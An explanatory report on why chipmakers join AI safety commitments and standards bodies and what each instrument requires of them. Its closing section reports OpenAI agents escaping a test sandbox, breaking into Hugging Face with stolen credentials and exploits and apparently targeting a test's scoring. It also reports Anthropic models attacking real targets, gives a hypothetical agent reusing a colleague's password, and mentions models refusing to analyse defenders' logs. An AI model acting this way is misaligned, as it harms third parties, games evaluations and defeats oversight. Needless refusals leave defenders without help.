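# Chipmakers and AI safety standards: why they take part and what they contribute

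## Chipmakers, the computing stack and kinds of safety standard

Chipmakers design or manufacture computer processors. The most important ones for artificial intelligence sell accelerators, which are chips that run the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs). Several chipmakers have taken part in AI safety by signing public promises, sending engineers to standards groups and building safety functions into their products. Nvidia has the fullest record of this work, and AMD, Intel, Arm and Qualcomm have done some of it.

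Most discussion of AI safety concerns model developers, the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers can change how their models behave, but a company that only sells chips can't. Its possible contribution to safety depends on where its products sit in the computing stack and what anyone can observe from there.

### From the chip to the chatbot

The computing stack is the set of layers from the chip up to the application. A person might paste a mail server's source code into a chatbot and ask it to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. That person may be the server's administrator or a thief. For each layer, from the bottom up, the question is who could tell that such a request had come in and who could do anything about it.

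The accelerator is at the bottom of the stack. Before the request reaches it, software cuts the text into short fragments called tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The chip multiplies those lists by much larger tables of numbers, called weights, which make up the trained model. Everything about the mail server is in the chip's memory in some form, but the circuits do the same kind of multiplication whether the request is for an exploit or a poem. The chip's own sensors and counters record measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use. A chip designer such as Nvidia receives no data from a GPU it has sold unless the owner runs software that reports back.

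The next layer is firmware, the code stored on the device that starts it up. After the sale, the hardware company has more control at this layer than at any other, and the owner has less. The chip's designer writes and cryptographically signs the firmware, and a modern data-centre chip will not load firmware without a valid signature. The checks begin in the root of trust, the small part of the chip whose keys and code every later security check depends on. The root of trust also lets the chip prove to a remote party what it is and what software it has loaded, a process called attestation.

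The layer above the firmware consists of the driver, which lets the operating system use the chip, and libraries of ready-made mathematical routines. Nvidia's software at this level is CUDA and AMD's is ROCm. Logs from this layer can show which program started a calculation, how big the tables of numbers were and how many chips took part. An analyst could probably use them to distinguish the training of a large model from a chatbot answering questions, but could not pick out the mail-server request. The chip designer writes most of this software, but the machine's owner decides which version to install and can also rewrite ROCm, which is open source.

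The words become readable again in the runtime, the program that loads the model, gathers incoming requests and sends back answers. It holds the tokens and the table for turning them into text, so whoever operates it can read or filter what passes through. Nvidia and open-source projects publish runtime software, and the large model developers tend to run their own. The next layer is the model, whose training largely determines whether the user gets an exploit, a refusal or a question about who owns the server. The top layer is the product. The company behind it has the user's account and past conversations, so it could notice that the same person asked about eleven other mail servers last week and close the account.

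One company usually runs everything in a commercial chatbot from the runtime upwards, on another company's machines. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. All five are American, and all but Meta are major cloud companies that rent out part of theirs. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A cloud company knows who its customer is, how many chips the customer rents and for how long. On an ordinary server, the cloud company's administrators could in principle also read the memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running code and keeping data in a hardware-protected area.

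The layers of the computing stack where somebody can understand a request are also the easiest for a determined user to do without. Suppose a thief downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and runs it on a GPU at home. There is no account to close and no cloud company to ask questions. The model still has any refusals its developer trained into it, but a competent user can often train them out. Apart from the developer, the chipmaker may be the only outside company with code still in the machine. This accounts for much of the interest in chipmakers as contributors to safety. It also accounts for much of the difficulty, because nothing at the level of firmware distinguishes an exploit from harmless text.

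### Who makes the hardware

Nvidia, AMD and Intel mainly sell hardware, and Nvidia is by far the largest of them in AI. In November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue. The Observer reported that Nvidia published these results under an interim chief executive, Colette Kress, five days after its co-founder Jensen Huang resigned.

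Over half of Nvidia's revenue comes from hyperscale customers, a small group of companies that operate the very largest data centres. Several of them also design their own chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of the quarter's sales, while smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises accounted for $47.5 billion.

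According to Epoch AI's estimates from January 2026, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total computing power of AI chips, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. AMD is far behind. Epoch's median estimates for the third quarter of 2024 were about 791,000 of Nvidia's H100 and H200 accelerators and 94,000 of AMD's MI300X. These shares are rough because Epoch compares different chips by converting each into a number of H100s according to its rated speed, which leaves out differences in memory and software stability.

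The share matters for safety because it limits how far any one vendor's safety function can reach. Something that Nvidia builds into its firmware could in time cover most of the world's new AI computing power. It would not touch Google's chips, or those of the Chinese company Huawei, which Epoch says has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. (Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.)

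Nvidia and AMD design their main processors and have contract manufacturers make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. Intel designs chips and also runs factories. A contract manufacturer knows how many chips it has made and for which customer, which is useful to anyone who wants to count them. But it has no software in the finished machine, so it cannot see what the machine does.

Arm has traditionally licensed processor designs to other companies rather than selling chips itself, and it collects a royalty on each chip they ship. A security feature in an Arm design can therefore reach many firms' products, if those firms choose to include it. In March 2026 Arm announced that it would, like its customers, sell a complete processor, the AGI CPU. It now expects sales of $2 billion over its fiscal years 2027 and 2028, according to The Business Times' *Arm’s third-quarter revenue forecast above estimates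 but investors unimpressed* (2026).

Google and Amazon make both chips and models. Most of Google's computing capacity comes from its own accelerators, called TPUs. Epoch puts Google's total capacity at the equivalent of about five million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world's total. Google once reserved TPUs for its own use but now sells them. The Standard's *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow* reports that in 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with tens of billions of dollars' worth. Buyers get several layers of the stack at once. In *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, Haranas (2026) quotes Google Cloud's chief executive describing a TPU system as a combination of hardware, system software and compilers. Google can be responsible for every layer of its own chatbot, from chip design to product, but when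 Anthropic runs a model on TPUs, Google supplies only the lower layers. A safety promise from Google is therefore weak evidence about chipmakers as such, because Google may be making it as a model developer.

The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to Nvidia. It trains a family of open-weight models called Nemotron, and in December 2026 it announced a fourth generation, with the first model, Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027. A smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Decision, has 8 billion parameters and chooses from a fixed set of options. Nvidia suggests using it to judge whether an AI system's proposed action meets defined criteria, or whether to hand the decision to a person. Nvidia is partly a model developer, then, and shares the responsibility developers have for what their models will and won't do. But customers who download Nemotron can run it without Nvidia being able to monitor it,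 so Nvidia shapes the model in training and then gives up most of the control that a chatbot company keeps.

### What people call a standard

Companies use the word "standard" loosely, for documents and tools that differ widely in who writes them and whether firms face consequences for ignoring them.

| Instrument | Who writes it | How anyone checks conformity | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
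| Voluntary commitment: a public promise that no court or regulator enforces as such | The companies that sign, often with a government as host | Companies report on themselves; outsiders compare the reports with the promise | Mostly bad publicity |
| Technical standard: requirements or methods precise enough to test against | Expert committees at a recognised body, such as ISO or IEC | An outside certifier, or the company itself, carries out audits and tests | The company may lose its certificate, and customers who insist on one |
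| Industry specification: a shared technical description that lets products work together | A consortium of companies | Members test products against the text and against each other | The product may not work with others, or may lose the right to a logo |
| Benchmark: a set of tests that yields scores | Anyone, including a vendor | Someone runs the tests | Nothing, unless a contract or rule requires a score |
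| Reference design: a worked-out system for others to copy or adapt | Usually one vendor | Usually nobody does, though some vendors certify copies | Nothing, except perhaps loss of the vendor's support |
| Law | A legislature, or an agency with powers from one | Regulators investigate and courts decide | Fines, bans on sales, sometimes prison |

These categories overlap. An industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, wrote the specification for the small security chip now found in most business laptops, and ISO and IEC later adopted it as an international standard. Laws also draw on standards. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that follows a standard written for the Act and officially listed by the EU is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Even a voluntary promise can acquire some force, because American consumer-protection law allows the Federal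 Trade Commission to pursue a company whose public statements deceive its customers, though this is much narrower than a legal duty to keep the promise.

Nvidia recently launched the Model Risk Bench alongside its new Nemotron models. It presents the benchmark as a way for organisations to evaluate models for risks in areas such as cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. Contributors include Microsoft, Cisco, Hugging Face and the research organisation MITRE. An enterprise can test a model, train it further to reduce a problem and then test it again. This seems useful, and the number of contributors may help the benchmark spread. But the type of instrument matters, because a firm that gets a poor result on a benchmark can still deploy the model without breaking any rule. Nvidia also trains models that customers might use the benchmark to judge.

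### What people call safety

"Safety" covers at least four separate problems, and a chipmaker's skill at one is poor evidence of its skill at the others.

Functional safety, the engineering discipline that keeps equipment failures from injuring people, is the oldest of the four in the hardware business. If a stray particle flips a bit in the computer that controls a car's brakes, for example, a chip designed for functional safety can catch the error by running the same calculation on two cores and comparing the results. The car can then fall back to a safe state. Chip companies that sell to carmakers have long experience with this work. But it doesn't address the mail-server request, where the danger comes from a calculation that runs correctly. A vendor could hold every relevant certificate for its car chips and still have no policy on dangerous model capabilities.

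Chipmakers are also strong on system security, which means keeping unauthorised people away from data, software and model weights. Google's TPU 8tx, for example, pairs Google's accelerator with AMD processors and encrypts data in hardware during processing, for government agencies and regulated industries, according to The Indian Express' *Google unveils new AI chip variants as cloud demand surges*. Few companies outside the hardware business could supply this. But it protects whoever rents the machine. If our thief rents one and runs an open-weight model on it, the encryption that keeps a hospital's records private will also keep the cloud company from seeing the exploit.

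A model is misused when a person gets its help in doing harm. The main defences are refusals, filters on requests and answers, and account monitoring, all of which belong to the upper layers of the stack. If the person uses a commercial chatbot, the company that sold the GPUs has no part in the decision to answer. If the person uses Nemotron, Nvidia does have a part as the model's developer, because it chose the training data and decided to publish the weights, but its role as a chip seller is the same in both cases.

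Loss of control is a different problem because it can happen without anyone having bad intentions. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps. If the server's administrator tells an agent to repair the flaw, the agent might lack the necessary permission, find a colleague's password in an old file and log in with it. A hardware company can help by selling a data processing unit, a separate processor on the server's network card that filters traffic independently of the main machine. With the right rules in place, that processor could block the agent's connection. It would not change the agent's readiness to use the password, which depends mainly on how the developer trained the model and on the instructions and tools the administrator gave it.

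## What chipmakers have signed and what it requires of them

Nvidia has signed three sets of government-backed AI safety promises since 2023, more than any other company that mainly sells chips. Governments aimed all three at model developers, so it matters which promises apply to Nvidia's chip business and which apply only to the Nemotron models it publishes. Nvidia's rivals have signed much less and have worked mostly in standards groups, where members contribute effort but promise little about their own products.

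### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Nvidia was the only one of the fifteen whose main business was selling chips. AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and Arm were in neither group.

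The companies promised to test their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks. They would protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems could and couldn't do, study the harm AI might do to society, and use AI to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

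*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House text for the July signers, has a scope clause. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models more powerful than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The promises on testing, securing weights, rewarding people who find flaws, marking content and publishing reports all refer to models or systems "within scope" or "in scope". No Nvidia model of 2023 was close to GPT-4, so if the same clause governed the September group, Nvidia could have published all its models without having to test any of them. The September announcement has no scope clause, so Nvidia's obligations may have been wider.

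The commitments had little to do with hardware, as the promise to protect model weights shows. The signers promised to protect their own unreleased weights by limiting access to employees who needed it and running a programme to detect insider threats. For Nvidia, this meant guarding Nemotron's weights until it published them. The promise didn't require chipmakers to build confidential computing into every data-centre chip they sold so that a data centre's staff couldn't copy its customers' weights.

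Information sharing is the commitment a company could most easily keep in its role as a chipmaker. Signers agreed to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, and gave as an example the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement and standards agency.

The government named nobody to check whether the companies kept these commitments and set no penalty for breaking them. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law for frontier models, so the commitments probably still stand on their own terms, although the pages that record them are now in an archive of the Biden White House.

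The White House announced that the eight companies "commit", while Finkle, in *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety* on the company's blog, used the slightly weaker phrase "announced support". He also described Senate testimony given the same day by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, who pointed to two pieces of safety work. One was NeMo Guardrails, open-source software that developers can use to keep a chatbot's answers accurate, appropriate and secure, and the other was a set of internal guidelines for managing the risks of AI models. Nvidia had released NeMo Guardrails in April, five months before it joined the commitments, so the software is evidence that Nvidia was already doing safety work, but not that the commitments led to any.

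### The NIST consortium

Five months later, on 8 February 2024, the Commerce Department announced a consortium under the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. More than 200 organisations joined, and hardware companies were better represented than in the White House commitments. SiliconANGLE's *Major tech companies join US AI safety consortium to set standards* (2024) lists Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm as members. The consortium was to help develop guidelines for security, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), evaluating models' capabilities and safety, and watermarking AI-generated content.

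Members promised to take part in this work, but joining did not oblige them to change any product or follow the resulting guidance. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, Berry said that Nvidia would join working groups and contribute computing resources, best practices for risk management and model transparency, and its own open-source tools for safety, red teaming and security. Computing resources are the only item on this list that a chipmaker is unusually well placed to provide. Testing a large model thousands of times requires accelerators, which a university or a small charity may not have. OpenAI or Microsoft could have offered the other kinds of help just as well.

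By July 2024 the institute had issued guidelines on how developers can prevent people from misusing capable models, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). NIST had also finished documents on managing the risks of generative AI and on developing it securely. But NIST and the institute issued these documents themselves, so it is hard to tell what, if anything, any one member such as Intel contributed.

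In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it still tests some frontier models. It is much less clear what the consortium has produced since then.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Samsung Electronics, which makes memory chips and processors as well as phones. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia joined on 7 February 2025, together with Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai, when the British government updated its list. The Paris summit, where signatories were expected to have their safety frameworks ready, began three days later. AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Arm and Huawei were still not on the list.

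These commitments are harder to keep than the White House ones because a company must decide in advance when it would stop. Each signatory promises to publish a frontier safety policy that explains how it will assess the risks of its models. It must define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and it must not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards can't keep the risk below that point. For example, a developer might decide that a model mustn't give an amateur serious help with making a nerve agent. It would then need a test for that ability and safeguards against it, and would have to abandon the model if the safeguards failed.

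Nvidia has published such a policy, and outside groups have since graded it. But every step in the procedure applies to a model that the signatory itself is developing or deploying. The commitments don't require an equivalent for a chipmaker's main business, such as a rule that it will stop supplying a customer whose model has crossed an intolerable threshold. Nvidia could keep all of them while selling accelerators to a developer that had published no safety policy.

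Anyone who wants to know whether a company is meeting the commitments has to check for themselves. The British government keeps the list of signatories, and the companies publish their own policies, which outsiders can compare with the commitments. A company that fell short would mainly risk embarrassment.

### The accord of September 2026

The newest and shortest promise is the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. News reports use either half of the title as its name. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia. The other five signers were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Microsoft's Satya Nadella or Amazon's founder, Jeff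 Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The accord has four layers, and the foundation is a set of internal controls. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* quotes the commitment that each company will "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment". The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking or getting into technical systems in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and any problems get fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who gives a second opinion. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the process and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

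Because the accord refers to a company's controls on "its models", the internal controls apply to Nvidia only through Nemotron and whatever else it trains. They don't cover its accelerators, which have no alignment to monitor, or the models that OpenAI trains on Nvidia's chips. The promise to monitor deployment is hard for an open-weight developer to keep, since Nvidia can't watch the copies that customers download. It is also unclear whether Nemotron counts as a frontier model, since the published accounts of the accord don't define the term.

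The layers for the internal team, the auditor and the board committee check the internal controls, which concern models. Any large company can hire an auditor and form a committee, but an auditor who followed the text would examine how Nvidia trains and tests Nemotron. She would have no reason to ask whether thieves could steal the keys that sign Nvidia's firmware, or whether its chips were turning up in places where export law forbids them.

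Two looser passages in the accord could apply to the chip business. One is a general statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which would include accelerators. The other commits the companies to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices for the safety of their systems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes at length from the accord, including a remark that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. If Nvidia wanted to bring hardware checks into the accord, the regular meetings would be the place to propose them, though the text doesn't oblige it to. AMD's missing signature probably makes little practical difference, because the specific duties would scarcely have applied to its main business.

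Officials met the six companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the accord's deadlines as the White House described them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, a softer promise than the others.

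An outsider can check whether companies meet the reported milestones, such as Nvidia naming an auditor by the new year. It would be much more useful to know what the auditor examined and found, but the milestones don't require companies to publish that.

The administration announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can still act against a signatory that deceives its customers about keeping the accord, but the omission may give companies reason to doubt that the administration wants it to. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February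 2027, according to the timetable in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and its report might give the accord more weight or replace it.

### A standards body without a chipmaker

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all signed the accord, had already begun planning a more demanding scheme. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded largely by industry, that would test the most powerful models before their release. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on the idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion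 is a serious penalty because the law requires most brokers to belong.

The three companies hoped to launch the group, under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. No credible report of a launch had appeared by early December. Without a law behind it, the authority would be structured like FINRA but have little of its power, unless customers or insurers started requiring its approval.

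李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays further reporting by The Information that the authority would support third-party testing before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also explain how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. That last task would fill a gap in the accord, which requires signatories to hire an auditor although nobody has yet said what qualifies one. The planners had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, since CAISI already runs some.

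No company that mainly sells chips belongs to the founding group. Google makes accelerators, but it belongs because of its Gemini models. Membership was still undecided in September. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though a developer could be added later if its model was capable enough. Nvidia, which develops the open-weight Nemotron models, might well be left out for the same reason. The White House had earlier drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but 李 reports that it stalled after Nvidia's Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed it. The administration then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first.

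Some developers object to the plan too. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His complaint about who writes the rules would also apply to hardware. If the authority required a particular kind of security in the machines that run frontier models, chipmakers would have to build it even though they had no vote on the requirement.

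Chipmakers are also missing from the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six governments and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026 (official announcement: Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go badly wrong, but nobody has explained how to enforce this. The call remains open to new signatories, and its organisers want everyone in the AI ecosystem to accept responsibility and accountability, a description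 broad enough to include chipmakers.

Nvidia and Arm sent representatives to Buckingham Palace on 4 December, when King Charles III launched the ten Dumfries House Principles for AI. Nvidia helped to develop them, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that the companies agreed to the principles but that none formally signed and there is no reporting requirement, so it is a stretch to call them a commitment. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one principle on blame: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Nvidia is a developer where Nemotron is concerned, but it is neither a developer nor a deployer when it sells accelerators to somebody else.

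### What the other chipmakers have joined

AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and Arm do more in industry groups than in government pledges. These groups produce benchmarks, guidance and specifications, and engineers can settle questions there that a one-page accord leaves open. (Nvidia has also launched a coalition of its own, the Open Secure AI Alliance.)

The Coalition for Secure AI began in July 2024 under OASIS, a standards organisation, with Intel and Nvidia among its founding sponsors. It writes guidance and develops tools for securing AI systems, including ways to check where a model and its software came from. Sponsors pay for the work and send people to do it, but they do not commit to adopting what the coalition produces.

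MLCommons is more familiar to the hardware industry because it runs MLPerf, the tests on which chipmakers compete for the fastest accelerator. In October 2023 it set up a working group on AI safety, and Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm were among the first participants. The group published a trial version of its benchmark in April 2024. It had sorted the harm a chatbot might do into thirteen categories but written tests for only seven, and it warned readers not to use the trial to judge whether a system was safe. The group released the finished benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024, with twelve categories and a five-step scale from poor to excellent. Shaona Ghosh, a researcher at Nvidia, was first author on the paper describing it.

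Her position on the paper is better evidence of real work than a logo on a membership page. But the work was deciding which chatbot answers are harmful and how to grade them, which is a model developer's skill that Nvidia has because it trains models. As with other benchmarks, a poor AILuminate grade has no automatic consequence.

Hardware matters more in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Arm and Intel founded in February 2021 with Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and Truepic. In January 2022 the coalition published the first version of its specification for attaching a signed history to a picture or video. Software on a phone computes a hash, a short number derived from all the image data, places it in a record with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone who receives the picture can compute the hash again and check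 the signature. If somebody has altered the image without adding a properly signed entry to its history, the two hashes won't match.

Signed records of this kind are reliable only if the signing key stays secret. If an app holds the key in ordinary memory, malicious software may steal it, and the thief can then sign forgeries. A chip can keep the key in a protected area and do the signing there. Qualcomm, working with Truepic, added support for signed photographs to a flagship phone processor in 2023, and Samsung began attaching C2PA records to AI-edited pictures on its Galaxy S25 phones in 2025. A model developer would struggle to provide this protection. It is also directly relevant to the 2023 White House promise about marking AI-generated content, which Qualcomm and Samsung never signed.

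The specification is still a modest safeguard, because a forger can strip the record from a file and a genuine picture may have no record. It is also hard to tell how much of the text Arm or Intel contributed, because the specification doesn't credit clauses to individual companies. Conformity is easier to check than compliance with any of the government pledges, since a tester can feed a signed file to a product and see whether the file verifies.

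The table sets out who checks each promise and what happens if a company breaks it.

| Instrument | Chip companies involved | What they promised | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nvidia | To test and secure their own AI systems, report on them and mark AI-generated content | Nobody named; companies publish their own reports | Bad publicity; possibly action over deceptive claims |
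| NIST consortium, 2024 | Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm | To contribute expertise and tools to shared guidance | NIST, which runs the work | No public penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Samsung; Nvidia from February 2025 | To publish a frontier safety policy and halt models whose risks they can't control | Outsiders who compare the policies with the text | Bad publicity |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nvidia | Controls on their own models, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | The auditor and the board committee, both chosen by the company | No enforcement announced; possibly action over deceptive claims |
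| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | None reported, apart from Google as a model developer | Not settled | Possibly accredited auditors | Not settled |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Intel, Nvidia | To fund and write security guidance | Members review each other's drafts | None for ignoring the guidance |
| MLCommons safety benchmark | Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm | To help design the tests | MLCommons grades the systems | A poor grade |
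| C2PA specification | Arm, Intel, Qualcomm, Samsung | To write or support a shared format for signed media | Anyone with software that reads the format | The product's records fail to verify |

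## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its incident-reporting rules

In the government pledges, Nvidia accepted terms that others had written for model developers. In July 2026 it started a coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members share security tools and have drafted rules for reporting incidents that involve AI agents. The launch came two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

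### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from real systems. Two models escaped, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). They used stolen credentials and zero-day exploits, which target flaws unknown to the software's makers, to take test answers from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, separately investigated and found that about 700 agents running on the models had joined in. METR thought the attack was aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

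Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face's security team wanted a model's help to go through about 17,000 recorded events. AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?* recounts that the first models they tried refused, because the records were full of exploit code and attack commands. The mail-server administrator described in the first section could have the same problem, since a request to analyse an exploit looks much like a request to use one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which processed the records without refusing. They ran it on their own machines, so no credentials or attack data had to leave the company.

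This is a good but limited argument for making open-weight models available. A model that will analyze exploit code for Hugging Face will also do it for an attacker. The developer of a closed model could also address the refusals by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version. Confidentiality would be harder to fix, because customers of a hosted model normally have to send their data to someone else's servers.

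### How a chipmaker came to lead

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July. SiliconANGLE reported roughly two dozen founding members, while Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* describes a roster of 35 logos. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Microsoft, Adobe, Visa, BlackRock and one other large chipmaker, Intel.

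Nvidia's position in a political argument explains its leading role better than the attack does, since the attack didn't depend on hardware. Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which the White House accused of copying American models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in open models, was already organising their defenders. Tech.eu, citing TechCrunch, traces the alliance to an open letter, signed by more than 200 technology companies, that asked the White House to support open-source AI. The Hugging Face incident then gave some of the same companies a security problem to work on and an example of an open model helping the victim.

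OpenAI and Google signed the letter but did not join the alliance, and Anthropic and Meta are not members either. Their absence is a serious gap for a group that wants to learn from accidents with advanced agents. On 31 July, for example, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Cybersecurity Dive questioned how widely the alliance's reporting rules would be adopted without OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies are also working with Google on the planned Standards Authority, which will write its own incident-reporting rules, so the industry may end up with two sets.

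In September the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, took over the alliance. The transfer should make it harder for Nvidia to steer the group alone. But Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, the victim in the alliance's account of why it was founded, for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Nvidia and Hugging Face are two of the five companies that led the drafting of the reporting rules, and they will become one company if the sale goes through.

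### What SAFE would require

The alliance published its draft rules on 4 August under the name Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. SAFE would be a body that collects incident reports in confidence, looks for recurring failures and recommends ways to prevent them.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three kinds of event that members would have to report: an AI system accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator has begun to suspect that it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses. The agent in the first section finds a colleague's password and logs in with it. If the password opens only a server that its own company runs, and no confidential data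 gets out, the event probably falls outside the three categories. If the password opens a supplier's server, the company would have to report the event.

The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," and that a belief that the environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it". The second point closely fits Anthropic's case. This rule seems right to me because the owner of a hacked server suffers the same damage whether or not the agent thought the server was real.

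Members would also have to preserve as evidence the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Nearly all of this comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder. The harness is in the upper layers of the computing stack, and an accelerator's counters could not replace it. Nvidia's chip business would therefore have little to report. Its model business would also have little, because the customers who run Nemotron keep the logs. For open-weight models, SAFE would depend on the companies that deploy them.

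Members would notify affected organisations of an incident as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data. SAFE would receive a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary factual report would be published within 30 days, where security, legal and investigative constraints allowed, and an update on repairs would follow within 90 days. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers".

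The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited anyone to comment on the draft or propose changes through GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit files. SAFE then had no launch date and no way to file a report. It is unclear what the comments have changed since, or whether SAFE has started work.

### The deadlines applied to the Hugging Face attack

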